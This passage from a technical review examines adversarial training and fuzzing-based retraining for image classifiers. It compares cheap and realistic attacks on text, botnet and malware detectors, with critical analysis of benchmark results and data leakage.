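2. Over 200 to 300 batches it fell to about 0.3, with little visible effect on robustness.
3. Robust accuracy then dropped steeply within about 75 batches. Between two saved copies 100 batches apart, accuracy against PGD fell from 44% to 11%, and accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%.
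4. Accuracy against a PGD attack with only three steps climbed to 86%, even though ten steps defeated the network.

The last result means that a tester who replaced FGSM with a short many-step attack would have seen an improvement just as the network lost its robustness.

The usual explanation is that the loss surface bends, so the slope at the original image no longer predicts the loss at the end of FGSM's full step. Let *t* be the fraction of the full step that the attack has taken, and compare two made-up loss curves along its path:

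$$L_1(t) = 1 + 4t \qquad\qquad L_2(t) = 1 + 4t - 4t^2$$

Both loss curves start at 1 with a slope of 4, so FGSM takes the same full step on each. On the straight curve, it reaches a loss of 5, the highest available. On the bent curve, the loss rises to 2 halfway through the step and returns to 1 by the end, so the attack does not increase the loss. A PGD attack with steps a quarter as long would stop at the halfway point and reach the loss of 2.

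FGSM training lowers the loss only at the point where the attack's single step ends. A network can lower that loss by becoming robust along the whole path or by curving the loss surface so that the endpoint is harmless, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two. Once the surface has curved, the attack stops producing hard examples and the network is effectively training on clean images, which fits the rise in clean accuracy that Pan measured.

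*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) provides direct evidence of the bending. It reports training images on which the one-step attack lowered the loss instead of raising it. A few of these images appeared before the collapse.

Pan also looked at why the network doesn't recover its robustness. He kept a running average of the network's parameters during training, and this averaged network still scored 44% to 46% against PGD while the current network's accuracy collapsed. When he then moved in small stages from the averaged parameters to the current ones, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but the network lost about three quarters of its robust accuracy. The training loss therefore provided almost no signal to reverse the change.

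Researchers have proposed other accounts of what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a network has learned to associate with a particular answer, which is close to label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had almost completely stopped using features that several classes share. Neither account rules out a bent loss surface, since learning a trigger could bend the surface.

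### When one step is enough

Until 2020, these failures seemed to show that training needs a many-step attack. Wong and colleagues then found that FGSM works much better if it starts from a random point within the limit. They trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested each with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts, again with ε at 8:

| Training attack | Clean images | PGD | Minutes |
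|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| The same, stopped early | 70.9% | 40.4% | 8.8 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

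Wong and colleagues think the random start helps because it gives the network more varied examples. FGSM from the original image nearly always moves a pixel up or down by exactly 8, so the network rarely sees smaller changes. A random start followed by a step of 8 or 10 produces many of these smaller changes. A step of 16 pushes every pixel to the edge of the limit, wherever it started, and the collapse returns.

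Early stopping is a separate remedy. The training program checks accuracy against PGD on a small batch of images and stops training when that accuracy suddenly drops. This fixed the two failed versions but lowered their clean accuracy by about 15 points, and both still performed worse than the versions that had not collapsed.

Wong and colleagues call random-start FGSM as effective as PGD training, which is true when it is compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported. That older network took almost 5,000 minutes to train when Wong and colleagues timed the original code on their own hardware. But PGD training with the same modern speed-ups as FGSM did 4.6 points better than the best FGSM version in their table, and took between five and six times as much computing time. To reach 45%, FGSM needed 6.3 minutes and PGD needed 17.5.

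To check whether PGD was missing weaknesses in the one-step network, Wong and colleagues calculated the exact share of test images that small MNIST networks would classify correctly under every allowed change. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a limit of 0.1, the share was 96.8% after random-start FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. Obfuscated gradients cannot distort this calculation, but it was too slow for larger networks or for a limit of 0.3.

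The method also worked on ImageNet, with smaller limits than most in the 2016 experiments. After about 12 hours of training, Wong and colleagues' network reached 43.4% accuracy against PGD at ε = 2 and 30.2% at ε = 4. Kurakin and colleagues' one-step network had classified only 7.5% of the repeated least-likely-label attacks correctly at ε = 4. These last two figures are only roughly comparable because the networks and test attacks were different.

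### Larger limits and newer one-step methods

Training with a random start can still collapse. Collapse becomes more likely as the limit ε grows, because the loss can curve more between the original image and the end of the step. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows this with a larger network on CIFAR-10, tested with AutoAttack. At ε = 2, plain FGSM training gave 74.7% robust accuracy and the random-start version gave 71.5%. At ε = 12, both scored 0.00% in all three runs, although plain FGSM still classified 80% of clean images correctly.

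Two newer one-step methods still worked at that limit. N-FGSM, which adds more noise before the step and doesn't cut the result back to the limit, scored 30.2%. The paper's own method, which replaces the noise with a different way of measuring the size of the change, scored 32.1%.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty fast methods three times each, with the same network, data and settings, to see how good one-step training has become. On CIFAR-10 with ε at 8, plain FGSM training scored 37.3% under AutoAttack. The score didn't fall to zero because the benchmark keeps whichever saved copy of the network did best against PGD on a separate set of images, which amounts to early stopping. Random-start FGSM averaged 43.1%, but with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs.

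The best published one-step methods did much better. NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, scored 50.1%. LIET, which tries to prevent collapse by removing information about the label, scored 50.0%. PGD training with averaged parameters scored about the same, at 50.5%, but took about 117 minutes, compared with 49 for NuAT and 43 for LIET. Pan and Yao also list PGD training without averaging, at 44.3%, and conclude that one-step methods can surpass PGD. The version with averaging is the fairer comparison, because the one-step methods used averaging too.

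Part of that success depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, NuAT fell to 14.4%, while averaged PGD training scored 26.9% and LIET 26.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET was level with averaged PGD training, at 19.9% against 19.8%. The comparison also depended on the test. On CIFAR-10, LIET scored almost two points higher than averaged PGD training under a 50-step PGD attack, but half a point lower under AutoAttack.

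Pan's one-step method uses the running average of the parameters as a safeguard. After each epoch, it tests the network against ten-step PGD, and if accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best, it replaces the current parameters with the averaged ones. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this safeguard, compared with none of four with it. The runs with the safeguard averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, matching many-step training in roughly half the computing time. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the method was slightly ahead of many-step training, though the safeguard never triggered there.

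A small change in the threshold could make the rescue fail. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final score of 50.6%. A threshold of 10 delayed the rescue by one epoch, but by then the average had deteriorated too, and the run finished at 7.9%. Four successful runs are also compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Pan saw one collapsed run keep a high PGD score on the images used for checking while its robustness on the test images disappeared.

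So a developer can train on an attack that takes less compute, but most of the compute savings depend on also running a stronger attack during training to catch a collapse in robustness. All of these attacks change pixels within a fixed limit, so the results don't show how the networks would handle other types of distortion.

### The best result on CIFAR-10

The highest published scores come from many-step training on a much larger scale. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a very large network against ten-step PGD on 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The network reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack with ε at 8, about 3 points above the previous record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench,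 the main public leaderboard. The best score may now be slightly higher, because *MeanSparse* (2024) reports that an extra step after training raises the AutoAttack accuracy of leading networks.

This record is weak evidence about the effect of attack strength. The network that set it has a 24-point lead over the networks in the FastAT benchmark, but it is also larger and was trained on thousands of times more images. Both versions of PGD training in that benchmark also used a many-step attack. Pan and Yao add that such large synthetic datasets may blur the boundary between training and test images and make a network look more robust than it is.

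More computing power alone is unlikely to bring the score close to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data, and the curve they fitted to the results levels off near 90%. In a small study, they also showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy under AutoAttack is also about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer match their original labels.

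## Retraining on fuzzed images

Software engineers had long tested ordinary programs by fuzzing, which means running a program on many randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. From about 2017 they adapted fuzzing to neural networks, and some then retrained the networks on the failures they found.

Fuzzing lies between surface-level augmentation and a strong attack. The edits are often simple, such as blurring an image or changing its brightness, but the fuzzer runs the network on each altered image and uses the result to decide which images to keep. Some fuzzers also follow the network's gradients, which makes them similar to PGD.

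### How a network fuzzer works

Many fuzzers for ordinary programs record which parts of the code each input runs, and keep the altered inputs that reach new code. A neural network runs the same code on every image, so DeepXplore, the first such tool for neural networks, counted neurons instead. Its measure, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates:

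$$\text{coverage}(T) = \frac{\big|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \ \text{for some}\ x \in T\}\big|}{|N|}$$

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons *n* in the set *N* whose output, out(*n*, *x*), exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one input *x* in the test set *T*. If the tests so far activate 32 of 100 neurons and a new image activates three more, coverage rises from 32% to 35%.

Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, describe a typical fuzzing loop:

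1. The fuzzer takes a seed from a queue. At the start, the queue holds images that the network labels correctly.
2. It alters the seed, for example by adding fog or changing the contrast.
3. It runs the network on the new image. If the label is wrong, it saves the image as a failure.
4. If the label is right but coverage has risen, the image joins the queue, so that later edits can build on it. Otherwise the fuzzer discards it.

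The engineers then add the failing images to the training data, with their seeds' original labels, and retrain the network. They usually generate these images against the old network, so this is a form of adversarial retraining.

Later tools refined how they measure coverage. DeepHunter, for example, also tracks how much of each neuron's usual output range the tests have reached. But Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, cite several studies that found little or no connection between coverage and robustness.

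### A test from the same generator

*CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) presents a fuzzer that alters images with a trained image generator. The generator learns to convert images from one half of a dataset into the style of the other half and back. The returned image differs slightly from the original and is used as the altered version. CAGFuzz keeps the five versions that a separate network rates as most similar to the original, then checks whether they raise coverage.

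Zhang and colleagues retrained several networks on the ordinary training images plus 65% of the generated ones, then tested them on the ordinary test images plus the remaining 35%. They report that the accuracy of VGG-19, a standard image network, rose from 77.26% to 95.96% on CIFAR-10.

The first figure is for the ordinary test images alone. With the generated images included, the original network scored 75.86%, so those images had lowered its score by only 1.4 points. Retraining then raised the score by 20.1 points, more than fourteen times that drop, so most of the gain can't have come from repairing weaknesses that the fuzzer exposed.

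The extra training may explain part of the improvement, because the original network was weak compared with the roughly 95% accuracy that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 can reach. Overlap between training and test images may explain more. CAGFuzz makes several near-identical versions of each original, so unless Zhang and colleagues kept all versions of an original on the same side of the split, the test set contained near-copies of training images. Even without that overlap, the test would only have used more images from the same generator.

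Zhang and colleagues also argue that examples made against one network help other networks less. They trained three small digit classifiers on 100 images each, then added FGSM examples made against one of the three. LeNet-1's accuracy rose from 59% to 70.6% with examples made against itself, but only to 66.6% and 68.6% with examples made against the other two. Adding CAGFuzz images instead raised it to 72.6% and improved the other two classifiers by similar amounts.

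This is at best weak evidence for variations that don't depend on the model, because the test set had only 40 images. One image changes a run's score by 2.5 points, which is more than CAGFuzz's lead over LeNet-1's own FGSM examples, although the scores are averages of five runs. The test images also appear to have been ordinary ones, in which case the scores don't measure robustness.

### Choosing failures by their loss

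Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, argued that coverage selects the wrong images for retraining. Their fuzzer, RobOT, scores an altered image by how much further an attacker could still raise the loss:

$$c(x^t) = \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \big\langle x - x^t,\ \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y) \big\rangle$$

Here *x<sup>t</sup>* is the altered image and 𝒳 is the set of images within the allowed distance of the seed. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. The score uses the gradient to estimate the largest remaining increase in the loss. A score of zero suggests that the search has reached a peak, but it can also mean that the gradient has vanished even though the loss is not high, which is the problem with obfuscated gradients.

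RobOT alters images by following the gradient away from the current label. It keeps altered images whose score is rising and those whose score is almost zero, so the retraining set includes both weaker and fully developed attacks.

Wang, Chen and colleagues ran RobOT and ADAPT, a coverage-guided fuzzer, for equal times of 5, 10 or 20 minutes on each of four image datasets. ADAPT found more failures, averaging 10,457 against RobOT's 7,897. But retraining on RobOT's failures raised robustness by an average of 39.67%, against 24.79% for ADAPT's. RobOT's lead varied widely between datasets. With 20-minute runs, the gains were 69.03% for RobOT and 27.24% for ADAPT on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, but 27.36% and 20.54% on CIFAR-10.

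They measured robustness as accuracy on 20,000 attacked images per dataset, half made with FGSM and half with ten-step PGD. Their definition requires attacking the model being tested, but they describe building one set of attacked images per dataset, which suggests that the old and retrained networks were tested on the same images. If so, the retrained networks' scores are only upper bounds on their robustness. The attacks were also mild. On CIFAR-10, FGSM changed each pixel by 1% of the brightness range, about a third of the usual limit of 8 out of 255.

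In the same paper, Wang, Chen and colleagues retrained networks on harder attacks, FGSM and PGD, then tested them on unfamiliar images from three fuzzers. Accuracy was lower than on FGSM and PGD images by an average of 18.64% for DeepXplore, 26.41% for DLFuzz and 23.09% for ADAPT. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was only 18% to 25% even with the best method of selecting training examples. The researchers concluded that examples from attacks alone were not varied enough.

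Training on the fuzzers' images also improved robustness to FGSM and PGD somewhat, with average gains of 31% for DLFuzz and 53% for ADAPT. Training on FGSM and PGD examples often did better on the three simpler datasets, but in that case the training and test attacks were the same.

Later work casts doubt on using RobOT's score to choose training examples. Wang, Wei and colleagues, whose 2024 paper introduced the fuzzer CLOVER, selected examples from the same pool in several ways. Random selection improved robustness about as much as a rule based on RobOT's score. RobOT's lead over ADAPT may therefore come more from how it makes images than from how it ranks them.

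CLOVER gives higher scores to failures whose close neighbours get the same wrong label. If the network gives that label probabilities of 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70 on three slightly altered copies, the score is their average, 0.57. Selecting by this score improved robustness by 11% to 18% more than random selection did. The test again consisted of 20,000 FGSM and PGD examples, so the result doesn't show how the networks would perform against stronger attacks.

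### The same repairs under AutoAttack

Ghamizi and colleagues found that none of the 30 software engineering papers they reviewed had used the strongest available attacks. They ran their own experiments with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines four attacks:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual training loss.
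- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, which can still guide it when the network is extremely confident.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the network's outputs, so misleading gradients don't affect it.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein found that some of the attacks failed badly on some classifiers, but at least one always worked well. AutoAttack can still miss mistakes. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) says that RobustBench therefore lists each defence's AutoAttack score next to its lowest accuracy under any known attack.

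Ghamizi and colleagues fine-tuned an undefended CIFAR-10 network for 40 more epochs. In two of the ordinary versions, they replaced half of the training images with either PGD examples or colour and geometric variations from AutoAugment, a standard augmentation method. For adversarial fine-tuning, they followed the method of Mądry and colleagues but kept clean images in the training data. All PGD examples had a perturbation limit of 8.

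| Fine-tuning | Clean images | AutoAttack | Natural corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.0% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary, original images only | 94.6% | 2.2% | 70.4% |
| Ordinary, with AutoAugment | 93.9% | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary, with PGD examples | 93.0% | 3.1% | 73.9% |
| Adversarial | 86.5% | 36.6% | 71.0% |

Under AutoAttack, retraining on PGD examples was barely better than retraining with AutoAugment, and neither differed from plain extra training by more than sampling error could explain. Adversarial fine-tuning, which also used PGD, did far better.

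The most likely explanation is that the added PGD examples were a fixed batch. The paper doesn't say so outright, but it describes one new example for each original image and treats the examples as a replacement for part of the training set. The low score also suggests this, because networks that train on fresh PGD examples usually become much more robust than 3.1%. If so, the gap between 3.1% and 36.6% comes mainly from generating new examples during training. The batch of hard examples gave the network almost no lasting protection, probably because it learned those particular perturbations, as Fowl and colleagues' network did.

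Ghamizi and colleagues repeated the experiment on five networks that were already robust, and the choice of images mattered more. Ordinary fine-tuning often destroyed the robustness that earlier adversarial training had built. One network, named Carmon after the researcher who first trained it, fell from 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack to 6.6% after more training on the original images. Its accuracy was 16.0% after training with PGD examples and 8.2% with AutoAugment. Training with the harder PGD examples gave better accuracy under AutoAttack than AutoAugment did on all six networks, but it rarely preserved a network's existing robustness.

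### When weaker attacks show an improvement

Adversarial fine-tuning of the five robust networks produced a more troubling result. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after fine-tuning:

| Network | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | 61.5% → 65.4% | 55.4% → 61.7% | 49.3% → 54.2% |
| Carmon | 70.6% → 77.3% | 63.7% → 73.1% | 59.5% → 57.8% |
| Rebuffi | 75.7% → 77.7% | 70.5% → 75.2% | 66.6% → 54.5% |
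| Gowal70 | 73.9% → 76.7% | 69.8% → 73.2% | 66.1% → 64.8% |
| Gowal28 | 70.4% → 71.7% | 66.3% → 68.8% | 63.4% → 62.2% |

Every network improved when tested with FGSM and PGD, but four of the five declined when tested with AutoAttack. With 1,000 test images, three of those declines are small enough to be chance, but the Rebuffi network's 12-point decline is not. A test like RobOT's, which combined FGSM and PGD, would have shown that network improving.

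The PGD search probably failed on the fine-tuned version of the undefended network, which scored higher against PGD (85.0%) than against the weaker FGSM (68.9%). PGD was the stronger attack on all five robust networks, so the attack itself was probably sound. The fine-tuned network seems to be the problem. It may have become so confident that the usual loss no longer gave PGD a useful gradient. It may also have learned to resist the search it trained on, as networks do in catastrophic overfitting. A developer who trained and tested with PGD alone would have missed the problem.

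Choosing the images by neuron coverage made the repair worse. On all six networks, the coverage-guided version did worse under AutoAttack than adversarial fine-tuning without a selection rule. The undefended network, for example, scored 67.9% against FGSM but only 23.8% against AutoAttack after a coverage-guided repair.

RobOT's loss score did no better. Two of the six networks trained with it ended up at about 10% accuracy on clean images, about what guessing would give. The other four scored between 3.5 and 10.6 points lower under AutoAttack than with unguided adversarial fine-tuning. Two other selection scores beat unguided fine-tuning on one network each, but by less than 2 points.

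These results are stronger evidence against the scores than against complete fuzzers, because Ghamizi and colleagues tested each score only as a way of choosing images. The guided versions also used a narrower selection of original images, which may have contributed to their poor results.

### Test images that leak into training

Testing with even a strong attack overstates a network's robustness if the network has trained on the test images or close copies of them. Fuzzing can easily cause this data leakage because engineers often take their seeds from the test set. Of the nine reviewed papers that retrained a network, seven evaluated it on the seeds used to generate the retraining data, and the other two held back part of the test set. None took all its seeds from the training set and reserved the whole test set for evaluation.

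To measure the effect of training on test images, Ghamizi and colleagues repeated some of their adversarial fine-tuning with seeds that they also used for testing. For the Carmon network with coverage-guided selection, accuracy rose from 50.4% to 62.7% under AutoAttack and from 88.0% to 95.2% on clean images. The scores rose because the network had been trained on the correct labels of the test images, and memorised answers are harder for an attack to change. The network had become no better at handling new images.

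Leakage raised the AutoAttack score in all twelve of the paper's comparisons. The smallest increase was 1.3 points. The largest was on Gowal28, where one selection method's score rose from 57.6% to 96.2%. That is far above any genuine result on CIFAR-10, but a 5 or 10 point increase from leakage would look like ordinary progress.

### Natural corruptions

Surface-level variation did better on common image corruptions. Ghamizi and colleagues tested their networks on 1,000 corrupted images, and fine-tuning with AutoAugment raised accuracy on all six.

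Much of this gain came from the additional training. AutoAugment did better than plain fine-tuning on only three of the six networks, and the differences were at most 3.3 points. It did better than adding PGD examples on four networks and worse on two. On this evidence, a developer who mainly expects blur and poor lighting has little reason to train on a strong attack. The same AutoAugment networks lost most of their robustness under AutoAttack.

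### Fuzzing studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies mostly do not address these criticisms. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) compares DeepHunter with three other tools on the faults they reveal, the naturalness and variety of their images, and their efficiency, but not on robustness after retraining. *DILLEMA* (2025) retrained an ImageNet classifier on the original images plus new ones produced by generative AI models. Accuracy rose by 52.27% on generated test images and by 20.19% on the original test set. As with CAGFuzz, the larger gain was on images from the same generator as the added training images.

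The newest study, by Vekariya and colleagues, is much larger. They ran 84 fuzzing campaigns on four image datasets, with seven coverage measures and three ways of choosing seeds. Their edits included fog, rain, blur and contrast changes. They set no strict limit on pixel changes because they wanted to imitate road conditions that a camera might record, rather than an attack.

The researchers retrained each network on failures found with one coverage measure, then tested it on failures found with the others. Average accuracy rose from 2.82% to 80.36%. It started close to zero because the fuzzer keeps only images that the original network gets wrong. The retrained networks learned to handle these weather and camera effects, at least on images like those in the test. The study included no adversarial attack, so it doesn't show that the networks can resist an attacker.

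The test images were also not fully independent of the training images, because every campaign used the same edits and took its seeds from the original test set. A retrained network could have trained on a foggy version of an image and then been tested on a blurred version of the same image. This overlap may also explain why accuracy on the original CIFAR-100 test images rose by more than 3.6 points, since the network had trained on altered copies of many of them.

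The study's most useful finding is that the variety of seeds had a large effect on the result, while the coverage measure had little. TensorFuzz's method, which keeps returning to recently altered images, found failures from only 7% of the available seeds on average. On CIFAR-100, retraining on those failures raised accuracy on fuzzed images by about 24 points but lowered accuracy on the original test images by 42.77 points. Retraining with a new method that limits how often the fuzzer can alter each seed raised accuracy on fuzzed images by 84.05 points without lowering it on the originals.

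A wider range of seeds probably made the training more useful, as the collapse on ordinary images suggests. But the new method drew on up to 99.4% of the CIFAR-100 seeds, so its network was trained on altered copies of far more of the test images. Repeating the comparison with seeds from the training set would show how much of the 60-point advantage came from variety and how much from leakage.

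## Cheap and realistic attacks on text, malware and botnet detectors

Altered malware must still work, whereas an image remains valid whichever pixels an attacker changes. Searching for altered files that work is slow, so developers may prefer to train on a faster attack that ignores this requirement. This only helps if the faster attack exposes the same weaknesses as a realistic one.

### Changing a file or changing its features

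Most malware classifiers take as input a list of numbers *x* = φ(*z*), called features, computed from a file *z*. These may record the file's size or the system functions it uses. A problem-space attack changes *z*, and the features are then recomputed from the changed file. A feature-space attack, such as PGD, changes *x* directly, whether or not a working file could have those features.

Some feature-space attacks preserve known relations between the features. In network traffic, for example, the total number of bytes equals the number of connections times the average bytes per connection, so an attack that changes one of these numbers has to adjust another.

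Dyrmishi and colleagues compared cheap and realistic attacks on three tasks, using the same number of training examples from each attack. The attacks differed greatly in speed:

| Task | Attack | What it changes | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | Characters | 0.15 |
| Text | PWWS | Words, to synonyms | 0.57 |
| Text | TextFooler | Words, to synonyms | 0.70 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | Features, freely | 0.12 |
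| Botnet traffic | FENCE | Features, within traffic rules | 0.95 |
| Windows malware | PGD | Features, freely | 0.002 |
| Windows malware | MoEvA2 | Features, within known rules | 36 |
| Windows malware | AIMED | The file itself | 45.3 |

They counted the synonym attacks, FENCE and AIMED as realistic.

### Misspellings and synonym swaps

DeepWordBug finds the words that most influence the model's decision and changes characters in them. It might turn "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy", while TextFooler might turn it into "faintly executed comedy". Both attacks use the model to choose which words to change, so the experiment mainly compares character edits with word substitutions. It doesn't show how well training on random typos would work.

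Dyrmishi and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for one epoch on ordinary text and four on adversarial examples. They then tested each model with TextFooler and with PWWS, an attack none of the models had trained on. PWWS also swaps synonyms, but it ranks the possible swaps by each word's importance and the swap's effect on the model's predicted probabilities.

| Texts | Training | Unaltered | TextFooler | PWWS |
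|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Ordinary | 83.68% | 5.49% | 12.22% |
| Film reviews | Misspellings | 83.40% | 9.34% | 19.57% |
| Film reviews | Synonyms | 80.49% | 17.72% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | Ordinary | 81.04% | 11.56% | 18.45% |
| Offensive tweets | Misspellings | 77.11% | 19.20% | 28.01% |
| Offensive tweets | Synonyms | 78.47% | 43.21% | 44.95% |
| News | Ordinary | 89.60% | 16.07% | 32.37% |
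| News | Misspellings | 89.80% | 17.29% | 39.87% |
| News | Synonyms | 89.90% | 26.14% | 45.72% |

Training on misspellings helped in every case, but training on synonyms helped more. On the tweets, PWWS had cut accuracy by 62.6 points. Training on misspellings recovered 15% of that loss, and training on synonyms recovered 42%.

The researchers then continued the misspelling training for up to 20 epochs, which gave the models about four times as many examples, but accuracy never reached the level achieved with synonym training. TextFooler, the synonym attack, takes 4.7 times as long per example, so by then the two methods had used roughly the same computing time to make examples. Synonym training therefore did better both at equal numbers of examples and at roughly equal computing time.

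PWWS was a held-out attack, but it belongs to the same family as TextFooler. Dyrmishi and colleagues didn't test the models on misspellings, where the ranking could well be reversed. Calling synonym swaps more "realistic" is also debatable. A spelling checker caught 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples and only 7.31% of TextFooler's, but people who write offensive tweets don't have to spell correctly. Synonym swaps may also fail to preserve meaning, since Hauser and colleagues found that nearly all the word swaps they analysed changed it.

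### Windows malware

For malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues used a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The AIMED attack makes ten changes to a malicious file and runs the result in a sandbox, an isolated computer, to check that it still works. A genetic algorithm then develops the more promising versions. The researchers made 1,500 examples with each attack and retrained the forest on them once. They tested the forest with AIMED on about 1,000 malicious files that it had detected before the attack.

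The original forest detected all the test files before they were altered and 76.25% afterward. Retraining on PGD examples raised this to 76.83%, a difference of about six files, which could easily be chance. Increasing the number of PGD examples to 6,000 made no noticeable difference. Retraining on AIMED's working malware raised detection to 95.24%. Retraining therefore recovered about 2% of the lost detections with PGD and 80% with AIMED.

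A random forest has no gradient for PGD to follow, so the researchers made the PGD examples against a separate neural network, which put PGD at a disadvantage. But this can't fully explain PGD's failure, because MoEvA2 failed too, and its genetic algorithm needs no gradient. All of MoEvA2's examples satisfied the known rules for the features, and each took almost as long to make as one of AIMED's. After retraining on them, the forest detected 75.75% of the altered files, slightly fewer than before.

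The test doesn't show whether AIMED training would protect against any other malware attack. AIMED changed the same 266 features in every training example, so the forest could have learned to treat those changes as a sign of malware. It would then score well against AIMED but might still miss malware altered in other ways.

### Botnet traffic

A botnet is a network of computers hijacked by an attacker. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise traffic from three botnets and tested them with FENCE, an attack that changes the feature with the largest gradient and then adjusts related features so that the traffic remains possible.

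Before adversarial training, the three networks recognised 0%, 84.85% and 70.84% of the attacked examples. After training with either PGD or FENCE, they all recognised 100%, even though the test used 100 attack steps and the training only five. The paper's closing discussion gives 99.70% instead, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

PGD training also reduced performance on ordinary traffic less than FENCE training did. The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 100 when a classifier's scores separate the two classes perfectly and 50 when they are no better than chance. For the Virut botnet, the area fell from 79.96 to 78.75 after PGD training and to 71.91 after FENCE training.

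There is a mathematical reason to expect PGD to work well here. Both attacks had the same limit on the total size of the change, but FENCE also had to obey the traffic rules. Every change open to FENCE was therefore open to PGD as well, so

$$\max_{\delta \in S_{\text{FENCE}}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S_{\text{PGD}}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

If training makes the largest loss in the PGD set small, the largest loss in the FENCE set must be small too. PGD only approximates the largest loss, so training on it doesn't guarantee this result. The argument doesn't apply to the text experiment, because the set of allowed misspellings doesn't include synonym swaps. It also doesn't apply to the malware experiment, where AIMED's changes were far larger than PGD's.

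### Direction, size and altered features

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain their results by comparing the changes the attacks make. For direction, they used the cosine between the cheap and the realistic change to the same input. For size, they introduced a measure called aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x_{nn})}$$

Here *D* is the Euclidean distance, *x̂* is the altered version of *x*, and *x<sub>nn</sub>* is the nearest original example that the model correctly places in the attacker's target class. An attack that moves a malicious file by half its distance to the nearest harmless file has an aggressiveness of 0.5. For text, the researchers measured the distances in the model's last hidden layer.

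| Data | Cosine | Aggressiveness, cheap attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

The malware result fits this account well. AIMED's changes were about 2,000 times as large as PGD's and went in a different direction. PGD altered nearly every feature slightly, while AIMED concentrated on certain groups of features, such as those recording which system functions a file imports. In the botnet data, PGD and FENCE both changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443.

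The direction and size of the attacks' changes don't explain why training on low-compute attacks worked completely for botnet detectors but only partly for text classifiers. In both respects, the two text attacks were at least as similar to each other as the botnet attacks, PGD and FENCE, were. For two of the botnets, FENCE's changes were about four times as large as PGD's, although the paper calls them similar.

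For text, the researchers point instead to the variety of the adversarial examples. TextFooler's examples were more spread out in the model's internal representation than DeepWordBug's, by 71.7% for positive film reviews. But the measure adds up each example's distance from the centre, so an attack that succeeds more often gets a higher total even if its examples are no more spread out. A developer could use these comparisons to judge whether an attack that needs little compute is worth trying, but three tasks are too few to establish the cause.

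### PDF malware and conserved features

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied detectors of malicious PDF files. One detector, SL2013, checks which of 6,087 common structural paths a file contains. Each path is a chain of references leading to an object in the PDF, such as a script. The paper's main realistic attack was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects, then checks in a sandbox that the file is still malicious.

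Their cheap attack works on the features. It starts from a malicious file's features *x<sub>M</sub>* and looks for an *x* that minimises

$$Q(x) = f(x) + \lambda \sum_i (x_i - x_{M,i})^2$$

where *f*(*x*) is the detector's malware score and λ sets the penalty for changing features. The program improves one randomly chosen feature at a time until no single change helps, then repeats the search from other starting points.

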